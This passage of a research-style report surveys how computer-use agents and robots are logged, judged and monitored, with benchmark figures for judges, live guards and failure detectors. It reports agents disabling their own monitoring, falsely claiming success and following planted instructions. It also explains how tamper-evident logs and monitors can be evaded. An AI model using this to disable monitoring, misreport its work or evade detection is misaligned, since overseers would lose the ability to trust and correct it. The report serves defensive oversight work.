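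The accessibility tree can supply the same context as text. The recorder in *Work2Skill* (2026) looks up the name, type and boundaries of the element at a given position, which turns coordinates into an entry such as "clicked the button 'Continue'". This works only if the application supplies the information. The most recent copy of the full tree may also be older than the click, so the recorder stores the time of each copy. The recorder in *A11y-CUA Dataset* (2026) also logs which window has focus, so a reader can reconstruct the whole sequence of a session.

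Catching a warning that appears and closes between two clicks still takes some frames captured at regular intervals.

### Inferring actions from video

Standard Intelligence labeled the training videos for FDM-1 with an inverse dynamics model, which infers actions from changes on the screen. p(doom)'s *Inverse Dynamics Model for Action-Annotating Screencasts* describes an open model of this kind. It takes ten screenshots, captured at five frames per second, and lists the clicks, key presses, scrolls and mouse movements it infers from them.

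On 44 manually checked clips of office work on Macs, the model's F1 score was 0.86. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where R is recall and P is precision, the share of reported actions that happened. This score could mean that both are 86%, or that one is 100% and the other about 75%. The model got the direction of mouse movements almost exactly right but was much less accurate about their length.

A model like this could in principle check an action log against the video. If text appears in a form but the log contains no typing, either the log is incomplete or something other than the agent entered the text. Neither p(doom) nor Standard Intelligence proposes this use, which is an inference from how the models work.

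At current accuracy, checking a log entry by entry would be impractical. If precision and recall are both 86%, even a complete and truthful log of 720 to 1,200 actions an hour would produce about 200 to 340 mismatches. Some actions also leave too little evidence. Standard Intelligence points out that nobody can identify a copy command from video until the copied text is pasted, possibly minutes later, and p(doom)'s model processes only two seconds at a time. The model can also output false actions that have no visible effect. Its accuracy on agents, which may move the pointer or enter text differently from people, is unknown.

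The check is more plausible for large gaps, such as ten minutes of visible typing with no log entries. Even then, this model would need a higher frame rate than one screenshot every five seconds.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

An action log is useful as evidence only if the agent can't change it or switch it off. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring while carrying out tasks. The safest arrangement is for a separate machine to write the log, using an account the agent can't access.

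A hash chain makes later changes detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different one. The audit log in *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that decides what agents may do, computes each entry's hash from the previous hash, the entry's number and its contents:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, i, contentsᵢ).

If someone changes entry 500, its hash no longer matches, and recomputing that hash breaks the link to entry 501. To hide the change, they have to recompute every later hash too.

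Anyone who controls the whole log could delete a day's entries, rebuild the hash chain and present a log with no visible breaks. The remedy, as Zorz (2026) explains in *Halo-record*, is to give someone outside the operator's control the number of entries and the latest hash at regular intervals. A rebuilt chain will not match those earlier values.

Logging an agent's actions adds little overhead. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder that adds about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. The recorder also publishes a fingerprint of each batch of events on a public blockchain, which costs $2.30 per 100,000 events with 100 events per batch. In the paper's tests, the full system detected every edited, deleted or reordered entry and raised no false alarms.

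Entries made since the last published fingerprint can still be altered without detection. If a fingerprint is published every 100 events, and the agent acts every three to five seconds, that gap covers up to about five to eight minutes of activity. An attacker who takes over the computer that writes the log can also add false entries from then on, and the chain will not distinguish them from true ones.

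#### Finding what was never written

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness in the harness, the software that runs tools for a model and usually also writes the record. They made one harness omit the model's reply in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in another 14. All 28 false records passed the harness's own hash-chain check, but a second log that the team kept outside the harness exposed every one.

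The second log, kept outside the harness, records all traffic between the harness and the model, every program started, and every file changed. A program then compares this log with the harness's record. Anything found only in the log counts as an omission from the harness's record, and anything found only in the harness's record counts as an addition or a change. In a test with rules fixed beforehand, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

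It also uncovered a real fault in SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent. SWE-agent rejects some replies, for example when the model requests several tools at once, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. This affected 19 of its 28 runs in the test. Nobody had tampered with those records, and nothing in them suggested that anything was missing.

None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework. Their own method logs the traffic to the model from outside the framework. The model never receives the output of the last tool in a run, so for that tool, the log contains only a code showing whether it succeeded. They tested the method on coding tasks that took at most seven minutes. With a computer-use agent, the traffic would include every screenshot, so the log would be much larger, but it would preserve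 exactly what the model received.

An operator may already have an independent record of the actions that matter most. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Yue Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that a claim such as "every external action is logged" can be checked only against a record that the agent does not write and in which every such action must appear. Their example is a mail gateway that logs each outgoing email. For the accounting agents, the record could be the bank statement. If a payment on the statement has no matching log entry, the log has a gap. If a logged payment never reached the bank, it either failed or was falsely logged. If the independent record is incomplete, Yue Zhao and colleagues would treat the claim as undecidable rather than assume that the missing part was harmless.

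A hash chain can also remain verifiable after the data it covers is deleted. In *aiAuthZ*, the chain covers fingerprints of the stored content, so an operator can erase old content without breaking the chain. An operator could do the same with video by adding each screenshot's fingerprint to the log entry for the action that followed. With a common type of hash, this would take 32 bytes per screenshot. If the operator later supplied the screenshot of a payment form, an auditor could confirm that it was the original, even if the rest of the video had been deleted.

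## How well models judge long recordings

Even with a complete record and a tamper-evident log, a person or model still has to notice what went wrong. For finished work, this is often a judge, a model that reads a trajectory and decides whether it fulfilled the user's instruction. In tests published in 2026, the best judges caught most faulty work on long computer tasks but also rejected a lot of correct work. Models did much worse on questions about events that lasted less than a second.

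### Telling near misses from successes

*AgentHorizon* tests judges on 166 hours of recordings of people working on Windows, macOS and Linux computers. Annotators wrote instructions in pairs that differed in one important requirement, then recorded themselves carrying out each one. Each recording counts as a success when paired with its own instruction and as a failure when paired with the other, even though it still shows competent, finished work. After review, the benchmark contained 1,373 tasks (523 successes and 850 failures). The annotation company reported about 2,700 hours of review, roughly 16 for every hour of recording, so careful human judgement can take far longer than watching the recording.

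In one failure, the user asked for a logo with a triangular accent, but the recording shows someone drawing a pentagon. The later recolouring and export are what the user wanted. All 115 steps look successful unless the judge compares the shape with the request.

The only fault is the mismatch with the instruction, so a judge can't detect it from the recording alone. Without the instruction, the open model Qwen 3.6 27B accepted about 99% of the recordings, whether or not they were successes. The design leaves out other common failures, such as crashes, loops and gradual drift from the task.

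The median trajectory has 121 steps and the longest has 358. The recordings average about 12 minutes. Agents' tasks can be longer. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of realistic computer work, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task.

The researchers tried two ways of showing a trajectory to a judge. A direct judge receives every screenshot and action in one request. To make the screenshots fit, they shrank each one to 512 by 332 pixels and, for some models, combined four into one image. A ten-digit account number that measures 100 by 16 pixels on a 1280 by 720 screen would shrink to about 40 by 7, probably too small to read. An agentic judge receives the trajectory as files and uses tools to choose which screenshots to open.

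The 528 hardest tasks form a separate subset. Three open models each judged every task eight times, and a task counted as hard if at most 18 of the 24 verdicts were correct. The main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, so a judge that always gives the same answer scores 50%. The table shows results on the hard subset.

| Judge | Valid work rejected | Faulty work accepted | Balanced accuracy |
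|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with tools | 28.2% | 10.0% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.5 direct | 43.6% | 19.3% | 68.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with tools | 34.4% | 10.3% | 77.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro direct | 30.0% | 15.3% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with tools | 23.3% | 24.6% | 76.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B with tools | 24.7% | 34.6% | 70.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B direct | 6.2% | 38.5% | 77.6% |

Models with similar overall scores can make very different errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro with tools and Qwen 3.6 27B without them have almost the same balanced accuracy, but Qwen accepts nearly four times as much faulty work, while Gemini rejects more than five times as much valid work. A developer choosing training examples might tolerate either error. An overseer who wants to catch misbehaviour would prefer Gemini, provided someone has time to review what it rejects.

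On the hard subset, GPT-5.5 with tools has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 28.2%. If both rates carried over to the example fleet's 8,000 daily recordings, 80 of them faulty, the judge would catch 72 of the faulty recordings and wrongly flag about 2,230 others. Most everyday work is probably easier to judge than the hard subset. GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy on the other 683 tasks was 92.6%, but if it made both kinds of error at the same rate there, it would still flag about 590 harmless recordings a day.

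Some of these errors may be mistakes in the labels. The researchers did not measure how often independent reviewers agree. They also selected the subset because models disagreed with the labels, so it will tend to include any labels that are wrong.

#### Whether tools help

GPT-5.5 scored 12 points higher when it could choose its screenshots, while Qwen 3.6 27B scored 7 points lower. Scores also depended on the agent program that ran the tools. Qwen scored 71.6% in Codex but 51.2%, barely better than guessing, in OpenHands. Operators therefore need to test a judge in the program they will use, because a published score for the same model may be off by 20 points.

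GPT-5.5 opened about 12 screenshots per trajectory, or roughly a tenth of them, which is close to the share of footage that people watched in Yao and colleagues' test on short videos. Opening so few screenshots is an efficient way to check a known requirement. But if a warning appeared only in an unopened screenshot, the judge could learn of it only from the list of actions, which may not mention it.

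Judging a trajectory this way cost 40 cents. An hour of recording holds about five such trajectories, so judging all of the example fleet's recordings would cost around $16,500 a day, compared with $6,500 for Gemini 3.8 Flash to read the video once at high resolution.

The newest judges in *AgentHorizon*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, date from April 2026. Nobody appears to have published *AgentHorizon* scores for later models such as Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4, which may well do better.

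### Unwanted side effects

Agents often misbehave by doing something extra, and judges were especially poor at identifying this. *AgentHorizon* divides failures into critical mistakes, where the agent does not achieve the main goal; misunderstandings, where a plausible misreading causes no outside harm; and bad side effects, where the agent achieves the goal but also takes an unrequested action that causes harm or creates a risk. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 accepted a 195-step recording in which the agent completed the requested work but also published text that nobody had asked for.

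Judges had to reject the recording and name the type of failure. GPT-5.5 with tools correctly identified 78% of critical mistakes and 73% of misunderstandings, but only 24% of side effects. Claude Opus 4.7 identified 12% of side effects, and Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 7%.

A model can reject a recording without identifying its side effect, so these figures do not mean that three-quarters or more of the side effects passed as successes. GPT-5.5 accepted only about 30 of the 301 failures in the hard subset. Even if all 30 were side effects, it rejected at least 77 of the 107 side effects there. It named the side effect correctly only about 56 times in the whole benchmark, so it rejected at least 21 of these recordings and gave another reason.

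The judge's stated reason affects what a human reviewer checks. If the judge reports only that the agent misunderstood a parameter, the reviewer may check the parameter, find nothing serious and close the case without discovering that the agent also published a document. Asking the judge separately to list everything the agent changed beyond the request might help, though the researchers did not test this.

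### When the agent says it succeeded

*OSReward* (2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 trajectories of up to 100 steps. The judges were far more likely to accept a failed run in which the agent declared success than to reject a successful run. In *AgentHorizon*, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned towards rejection instead.

The difference may come from who made the recordings. In *OSReward*, agents did the tasks, and their trajectories include their reasoning and claims. People made the recordings for *AgentHorizon*, so the screenshots come without any claim of success. If that is the explanation, judges will be more lenient towards real agents than the table above suggests. But the two tests also used different models and prompts, and no experiment has isolated the effect of the agent's claims.

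One precaution is to treat an agent's final answer as a list of claims to check, as the evaluation in *EVIDENT* (2026) does. A vision-language model first writes down the evidence visible in each screenshot, and a judge then checks each claim against this text. The judge's verdicts agreed with human verdicts more closely than those the same model gave from the raw screenshots, especially on long trajectories.

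The researchers point out that a model given all the screenshots at once has to shrink them, while a model that reads them in small groups can't see the whole task at once. Extracting the evidence one screenshot at a time avoids both problems. As with ledger-based monitoring, the result depends on whether the first model reads the evidence in the screenshots correctly.

A single verdict also does little to help a reviewer find the fault. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) instead requires judges to identify each step's subgoal, whether that subgoal was feasible at the time, and whether the step made progress. Labels like these could direct a reviewer to where a long trajectory went wrong.

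### What screenshots add

In *AgentHorizon*, a judge needed screenshots to tell successes from failures. In a test on 524 tasks, a judge given the instruction and the action log but no images reached a balanced accuracy of 57.7%. Given the instruction and just the final screenshot, it did no better than chance, at 49.1%. The last screen often shows finished work but not whether the earlier steps met the user's conditions.

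*Control OSWorld* (Sanchez del Rio and Terekhov, 2026) found that screenshots added little for a monitor that could already read the agent's text. Images matter more when there is no such text, as in recordings of people or the work of a model like FDM-1.

### Events that last less than a second

The pentagon stays on the screen for most of its recording, which gives a judge many chances to see it. *Moment-Video* (Liu, Zhu et al., 2026) tested what models notice when the evidence disappears almost at once. It used 1,000 videos, including 218 screen recordings and 121 scenes of industrial work, with one question about each. A question might be which button someone clicked to open the next page, or how many plastic caps a worker removed. In a sample that the team timed, half of the relevant events lasted 0.54 seconds or less. The videos are also short, with a median length of eight seconds.

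Of the 34 models tested, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Pro did best, with 39.6% of its answers correct. Most of the open models scored below 25%.

| | People | Seed-2.0-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 84.3% | 39.6% |
| Screen recordings | 82.8% | 33.9% |
| Industrial scenes | 92.5% | 41.3% |
| Counting questions, in any setting | 82.4% | 31.1% |

The human figures come from 15 people who gave 300 answers to 200 of the questions. The scoring was somewhat stricter for the models, which on multiple-choice questions had to pick the right option in every shuffled order. Those questions made up 24% of the benchmark, so the scoring rule can't account for most of the gap.

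The results include no Claude model, no GPT model newer than GPT-5.4 and no Gemini model newer than 3.1. Scores for newer models don't seem to be available, so the gap between people and the best current models is unknown.

#### More frames and better answers

Most models received one frame per second, which often misses events that last half a second. More frames helped some models considerably. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose from 26.9% at one frame per second to 38.3% at five, then fell to 36.6% at 16. Qwen3.5-27B improved only from 24.1% to 25.7% over the same range.

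Two annotators checked whether the frames the models received were sufficient to answer 300 of the questions. This separated errors caused by a lack of evidence from errors made when the evidence was there. GPT-5.4 had sufficient frames for 65 questions at one frame per second, and answered 38.5% of those correctly. At eight frames per second it had sufficient frames for 253, and answered 35.6% correctly. The extra frames gave it the evidence for many more questions, but it was no better at using that evidence. Four open models had sufficient frames for at least 278 questions at the higher rate, and answered between 21% and 32% of those correctly.

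For the example fleet, this means a model might miss most brief events even if the recorder captured nearly all of them. If capture rose from 40% to 95% of events and the model still noticed 35% of those captured, the share of all events both captured and noticed would rise from 14% to 33%.

Choosing frames for their relevance to the question did not help. Liu, Zhu and colleagues compared 64 evenly spaced frames with 64 frames chosen by each of two relevance-based methods. Accuracy changed by about a point at most, and both methods captured slightly fewer of the events than even spacing did.

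Models also answered some questions correctly without seeing the event. At one frame per second, GPT-5.4 was right on 23% of the questions for which its frames showed none of the necessary evidence. It presumably guessed, or inferred the answer from the surrounding scene. A correct verdict on a recording is therefore weak evidence that the judge saw what happened.

### Finding an event and reading it

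A model can fail because it misses an event among the other frames, or because it finds the event and misreads it. Baskar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *The Low-Frequency Trap*, separated these problems with artificial 24-second videos. Each video shows a ball bouncing off walls, an object blinking or a display changing from one state to another, and the model has to count the events, which number from 0 to 12. The researchers generated the videos from a timetable of events, so they could check the times a model reported as well as its total.

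The main model tested, Gemini 3.6 Flash, received about one frame per second. It counted correctly in 37% of the videos of changing states, 20% of the bouncing-ball videos and 6% of the blinking videos. A new state stays visible until the next change, so a later frame can still show it, but no later frame can show a blink that has ended. When the states changed no more than once a second, Gemini counted up to 12 changes with at least 80% accuracy. It never reached 80% accuracy on blinks, even when there was only one.

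The researchers then gave Gemini more help with the bouncing ball. Showing it four frames per second raised its accuracy from 19.6% to 29.3%. In another test, they gave it three frames for each bounce, one at contact and the others a tenth of a second before and after, so that it did not have to search the video. Accuracy rose to 68.6%.

Much of the original failure therefore came from not obtaining or finding the right frames. But 68.6% is an upper limit on what better searching could achieve, because the frames came in one group per bounce and a model could get the answer by counting the groups. Even with the right frames and this hint, Gemini could not keep track of a long series of events. Its totals were nearly perfect for up to five bounces, but its accuracy fell to 57% at eight and almost zero at ten or more.

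The same kind of help lowered Gemini's accuracy on the changing states from 37% to 6%. The table shows the same contrast for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol.

| GPT-5.6 Sol | Two frames per second | Only frames around each event |
|---|---|---|
| Blinks | 14% | 76% |
| Changes of state | 56% to 59% | 9% |

Baskar and colleagues think the models needed the frames between events to detect that one state had lasted until the next. This can't be the whole explanation, because a much smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, improved from 27% to 69% on the changing states when it received only the frames around each event.

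The findings suggest that action logs could help a judge find the agent's actions by pointing it to the frames that recorders such as NAPsack save around each burst of input. The judge could also receive frames taken at regular intervals, to follow what happened between those actions. The study did not test this combination.

#### Right totals from wrong events

At four frames per second, Gemini gave the correct number of bounces but mostly wrong times in 28% of the videos that contained a bounce. Checking only the totals would have missed this. The model may have had trouble assigning times to separate images, so the wrong times do not prove that it invented the bounces. Either way, a reviewer can't use them to check whether a bounce happened.

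Gemini reported too many events when a video had only a few, widely spaced ones, but too few when the video had five or more in quick succession. In those busier videos, it reported only 28% as many events as occurred, and about 71% of the events it reported matched a real one. A model's list of events from a busy recording is therefore more likely to be incomplete than to be mostly false.

Changing the instructions hardly affected accuracy. Gemini scored between 19.3% and 20.4% on the bouncing-ball test whether it answered directly, listed each event first, checked its own list or took the role of an expert auditor.

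### The effect of length

Accuracy in *Moment-Video* was lower on longer videos. Seed-2.0-Pro answered more than 41% of questions correctly on videos of under 20 seconds, 34% on those of 20 to 60 seconds and 5% on those of more than three minutes. The 5% represents one correct answer out of 21, so the true rate could be as high as about 24%.

Limits on the number of frames probably explain part of the decline. Many models in the test could receive at most 128 frames even at the higher frame rates, so frames from a three-minute video were at least 1.4 seconds apart. By the capture formula, a 0.54-second event then has at most a 39% chance of appearing in at least one frame. Service limits can be even lower. The version of GPT-5.6 Sol that Baskar and colleagues used accepted 50 images per request, enough for about four minutes of an agent's work at one screenshot every five seconds.

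A May 2026 study found that models monitoring text also miss more in very long transcripts than in short ones, but that repeated checks along the way and reminders of what to look for recover part of the loss.

In real deployments, models would have to judge much longer recordings than in these tests. The longest trajectory in *AgentHorizon* has 358 steps, while an agent that takes a screenshot every five seconds produces 5,760 screenshots in an eight-hour day. An operator who wants to rely on published accuracy figures would do better to split the day's recording into single tasks of a few hundred steps, have the model judge each task against the instruction the agent was given for it, and use summaries to look for problems that span several tasks.

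## Monitoring while the agent is still acting

A live monitor checks the agent while it works, so it can hold back an action, return control to the user or call in a stronger model in time to prevent harm. Reviewing a finished trajectory is too late to stop a payment or a collision. Live monitoring matters most when the harm can't be undone. In *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey of models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out that no filter can correct an unsafe movement afterwards. They add that when a robot has only milliseconds to react, a slow safety check can make even a correct decision useless.

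A live monitor also has less information than a judge that reads the finished trajectory. Suppose an agent booking a flight opens a folder of personal photographs. It may need a passport scan for the booking form, or it may be about to upload the photographs somewhere. The judge can tell which from the agent's later actions, but the monitor has to decide before they happen. Stopping the agent may interrupt legitimate work, and letting it continue may expose the photographs.

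### How many false alarms people can handle

A judge that reads each recording once can raise at most one false alarm per recording, while a live monitor can raise one at every check. A monitor that checks every five seconds makes 720 checks an hour, so a false positive rate of 1% produces 7.2 false alarms per agent-hour. To raise only one false alarm in 100 hours, the monitor needs a false positive rate of about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000 harmless checks.

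| False positive rate per check | False alarms per agent-hour | False alarms per day in the example fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.2 | 57,600 |
| 0.1% | 0.72 | 5,760 |
| 0.01% | 0.072 | 576 |
| 0.0014% | 0.01 | about 80 |

If a person needs five minutes to deal with each alarm, the alarms in the first row would take 4,800 hours a day, enough work for 800 reviewers, while those in the last row would take less than seven hours. False alarms will probably come in clusters, because a screen that triggers one at one check is likely to trigger another at the next. There would then be fewer separate interruptions than the table suggests.

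Establishing such a low rate also takes a lot of data. Even a test with no false alarms would need about 216,000 independent checks of harmless activity, or 300 agent-hours, to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.0014%.

Designers can reduce the burden on people by sending alarms back to the agent first, or by combining evidence from many checks before raising an alarm.

### Checking each action before it runs

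DeAction, the guard in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, inspects each action before the agent carries it out and sends any alarm to the agent. To pass, an action must serve the user's instruction and not someone else's, have no unauthorised or unwanted consequences, and plausibly contribute to the task. The action doesn't have to be efficient or even successful.

A guard model first makes a quick check and approves actions that are clearly normal steps in the task, such as opening the email program to send an email. Everything else goes to a slower analysis, in which the model looks for malicious instructions on the screen, works out what the click or key press means, predicts its consequences and decides whether it fits the task. If the guard model rejects an action, it gives the agent its reasons, and the agent proposes another.

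MisActBench, the benchmark used to test DeAction, contains 2,264 actions from 558 trajectories. Three annotators labelled each action and found 1,000 misaligned. In 562 cases the agent was following malicious instructions planted in its environment, in 210 it was causing harm through its own error, and in 228 it was doing something harmless but irrelevant. With GPT-5.1 Thinking as its model, DeAction had a recall of 76.8% and a precision of 89.9%, for an F1 score of 82.8%. Two earlier methods that used the same model had similar or slightly lower recall, but around 40% of their flags were false.

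Precision would be much lower in ordinary work. About 44% of the actions in MisActBench are misaligned, and the published figures imply that DeAction wrongly flagged 6.8% of the others. If only 1% of actions were misaligned, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 10%.

DeAction can tolerate many false flags because the agent can propose another action after each one. In live tests, it flagged 16% of steps, and in 78% of those cases the agent eventually proposed an action that passed. Adding DeAction changed success on ordinary tasks little, with the rate falling from 42.9% to 40.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and rising from 26.0% to 30.7% for OpenAI's computer-use agent. On tasks with planted instructions, the attackers' success rate fell from 60% to 6% against Claude and from 42% to 4% against OpenAI's agent.

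The main drawback is the added time. Checking took 7.2 seconds of the average 28.1-second step, even though the quick check alone approved 45% of actions, in about three seconds each. In a test on part of the benchmark, replacing old screenshots with written summaries cut the time to check an action from 18 seconds to 11 and also gave better results.

The quick check alone caught 87% of misaligned actions, compared with 75% for the full guard, but 29% of its flags were false, compared with 15%. An operator who would rather interrupt the agent too often than miss a misaligned action might prefer the quick check, which is also faster and cheaper.

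DeAction was best at detecting malicious instructions, which often leave obvious signs on the screen. It had more trouble with the agent's own errors. The test may also not represent those errors well. To get enough harmful ones, the researchers had a model choose an unwanted goal, such as deleting a file, and inserted the resulting actions into normal trajectories. Errors that arise naturally may be harder to distinguish from the surrounding work.

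### Watching the screen between actions

The screen can change after the agent looks at it but before its action runs. Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, cite an average gap of 6.5 seconds on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. Their system, NightWatch, covers this gap with a small model of 0.8 billion parameters.

NightWatch samples the screen ten times a second. A change gate calls the small model when at least 0.04% of the picture has changed, which makes it 25 times as sensitive as the 1% gate in Li and Shi's software. The model answers questions from a fixed list of 16, such as whether a new dialog has appeared or whether the button that the agent is about to click is still there. Each answer is a probability, and simple rules decide what to do with it:

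- While the agent is reasoning, a 50% probability of a new dialog, an error message or a different page cancels the reasoning, and the agent receives a new screenshot.
- Just before a click, an 80% probability that the target has gone, changed or been covered, or that a new dialog has appeared, cancels the click.
- After an action, a 99% probability that the screen has settled lets the agent take its next screenshot without further waiting.

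On 100 desktop tasks, NightWatch reduced the share of actions based on an outdated screen from 17.4% to 8.3%. The success rate was 68.0% with NightWatch and 66.3% without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. On 49 tasks from DynaCU-Bench, where screens change more often, the success rate rose from 39.5% to 44.2%.

Speed was a large part of the small model's advantage. It took about a quarter of a second to run a check before a click. A model more than 30 times as large took 7.6 seconds per call, and the agent using it succeeded on only 32.7% of the DynaCU-Bench tasks. A live monitor that reads the screen more accurately may still be less useful if the screen has changed by the time it answers.

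Su and colleagues built NightWatch to make agents more timely and did not test it for oversight, but parts of the design could help with it. If the warning about changed bank details appeared just after the accounting agent had decided to click, the question about new dialogs would probably stop the click. An operator could also add a question about whether the screen shows a payment form, and call a slower, more capable monitor if it does. The small model would need training and testing on any new question.

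Other parts of the design would have to change. When NightWatch cancels a click, it shows the new screen to the agent and informs nobody else, so an agent that tends to ignore warnings can ignore this one too. It also cancels at most two actions per step, which keeps the agent from getting stuck, but a system for preventing harm should stop after the second cancellation and ask a person.

### Adding up evidence over many steps

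A single check relies on little evidence. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) present a monitor that accumulates evidence throughout a run. They tested it on an agent that solved 290 of 361 OSWorld tasks and failed the other 71.

The agent's own reports were almost useless for finding the failures. It claimed success at the end of 64 of the 71 failed runs, and in 61 of those it mentioned no problem. In roughly 9,100 calls to the model, it never used the action for reporting failure. Its reasoning during the runs was more informative and included remarks such as "I've been going in circles".

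CURA combines six signals into a risk score, x, at each step. They include how often the recent reasoning contains remarks of this kind, how much text the agent writes and how far the next screen differs from what a successful run would lead to. A running total, S, then follows the CUSUM rule, short for "cumulative sum", which dates from 1954:

S ← max(0, S + x − k).

The monitor raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold, h. The constant k, which is 0.5 in CURA, makes S drift back towards zero when nothing unusual is happening. With h at 16.97, the value for a 10% false-alarm limit, a score that stays at 2 adds 1.5 to S per step and triggers an alarm after 12 steps. A single step with a score of 10 adds only 9.5, and S then gradually falls again. The rule is therefore good at detecting prolonged trouble but could easily miss one bad click in an otherwise normal run.

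The researchers chose the threshold h using only successful runs they had set aside, so they needed no examples of failure. They started with a high value and lowered it for as long as a statistical test showed, with 95% confidence, that the monitor would flag no more than the permitted share of successful runs.

| Limit on false alarms | Successful runs flagged | Failures caught | Median warning before the end of the run |
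|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 steps |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 steps |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 steps |

These limits apply to a whole run, so the limits per action are stricter. Successful runs seem to have averaged about 15 actions. If so, flagging 6.6% of those runs corresponds to a false positive rate of about 0.45% per action. Even that rate would be too high for the example fleet. If each agent completed ten tasks an hour, nearly all successfully, the monitor would raise about 5,300 false alarms a day.

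CURA caught 41% of failures at the 10% limit in a comparison that used fresh runs to measure false alarms. A much simpler monitor, which applied the CUSUM rule to the amount of text the agent wrote, caught 34%. CURA probably detects many failures because failing agents take longer and write more.

#### What to do after an alarm

Stopping the agent at every alarm reduced the share of benchmark tasks fully solved from 80.3% to 72.3% at a threshold that flagged 10% of successful runs, because the false alarms ended runs that would have succeeded. For an agent that can make payments, preventing a few serious mistakes might justify such a loss.

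Kumar and colleagues also tried having the alarm call a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, which could correct the agent or tell it to make a new plan. They reran 70 of the failed tasks at the 20% limit. The alarm sounded in 38, and 23 of the 70 succeeded. Using Claude as the planner from the start on all 70 also led to 23 successes, so the alarm did as well while using Claude on about half of the tasks. Some of the tasks would probably have succeeded on a second attempt anyway.

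#### Quick and confident failures

CURA caught 61% of failures on tasks that involved several applications, but only 22% in the browser and none in the media player or the document editor. The failures it missed tended to be short runs in which the agent showed no hesitation and then wrongly claimed success. CURA also can't detect a bad plan that the agent carries out smoothly. In one case, the agent correctly followed its plan for editing a document, but the plan made wrong assumptions about the style.

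The threshold also did not carry over to a different agent. When a stronger model did the planning, it produced three times as many false alarms, so an operator would have to set the threshold again after each major update. Kumar and colleagues advise against ever training an agent on its monitor's output, since the agent could learn to avoid triggering alarms.

### Monitoring robots

Robotics researchers call this task runtime failure detection. Some robot failures need a response within moments, while others become apparent only after the robot has made no progress for a while. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Sentinel, which uses a fast check for the urgent failures and a slower vision-language model for the lack of progress.

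The fast check tests whether a robot policy's successive predictions agree. Many policies predict a sequence of movements, have the robot carry out the first few, and then predict again, so each prediction overlaps with the one before. If one prediction has the robot passing an obstacle on the left and the next has it passing on the right, the overlapping parts disagree. A single disagreement may be chance, because the policy chooses randomly among reasonable movements, so Sentinel compares batches of predictions. It adds up the differences during the run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds the level that 95% of successful runs stay below.

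A robot that steadily puts an object in the wrong place passes this check. A second check therefore uses the vision-language model to assess, from the video so far, whether the robot is likely to finish the task within its time limit. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer. In simulations where most failures were of this kind, the fast check caught 44% of the failures and the two checks together caught 93%.

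In a test where a real robot had to push a chair under a table, the fast check caught eight of ten failures, the vision-language model caught nine, and the two combined caught all ten, after an average of 9.6 seconds. One of ten successful runs caused a false alarm. Because the test included only ten failures, the combination's true detection rate could be as low as 69%.

The consistency check has not worked well on newer robot models. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested it on π0.5, a model that follows written instructions on many tasks. The check's AUROC was 0.48 in simulation and 0.45 on a real robot, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

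#### Reading the robot model's internal signals

Bhardwaj and colleagues' own monitor uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes between receiving an image and choosing a movement. They trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of these numbers, to estimate how much of the task remains. The monitor compares this estimate with the normal value at that point in the run. If the probe estimates that 80% of the task remains when half the usual time has passed, the robot is 30 percentage points behind. The monitor raises an alarm when this gap becomes too large.

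The probe learns only from successful runs. It reads activations the robot model has already computed, so it takes only about 0.03 milliseconds, while a separate video model with 4 billion parameters took 550 milliseconds. In simulation, the probe caught 64% of failures at a 5% false positive rate, but its alarms often came late. Only 19% of failures had triggered an alarm by the middle of the run, and the average alarm came 60% of the way through.

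On a real robot, the probe's AUROC at telling failed moments from successful ones averaged 0.78 across six tasks, but it was 0.26 for pouring coffee beans without spilling them, far worse than guessing. The researchers suggest that a few spilled beans take up too little of the image to change the activations much.

Park, Li and colleagues (2026) also use internal signals in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, but they train their detector on failures as well as successes. Their labels record only whether a whole run failed. A failed run usually begins normally, so labelling every moment of it as a failure would mislead the detector. Instead, they train the detector to score the most suspicious moment in a failed run above any moment in a successful one, which teaches it to find where the run went wrong. The detector was about 13 percentage points more accurate than a vision-language monitor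 and more than 2,000 times as fast.

Such methods require access to the model's internals, so a firm that uses a robot model through a supplier's online service may have to rely on the supplier to run the monitor.

#### Predicting what a movement will do

Most robot monitors react after something has started to go wrong. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict the result of a movement before the robot makes it. One model is trained on successful and failed runs to estimate the risk in a camera image. A second model uses the current image and the planned movement to predict how the first model would represent the scene afterwards. The system raises an alarm if the estimated risk is too high in either the current scene or the predicted one.

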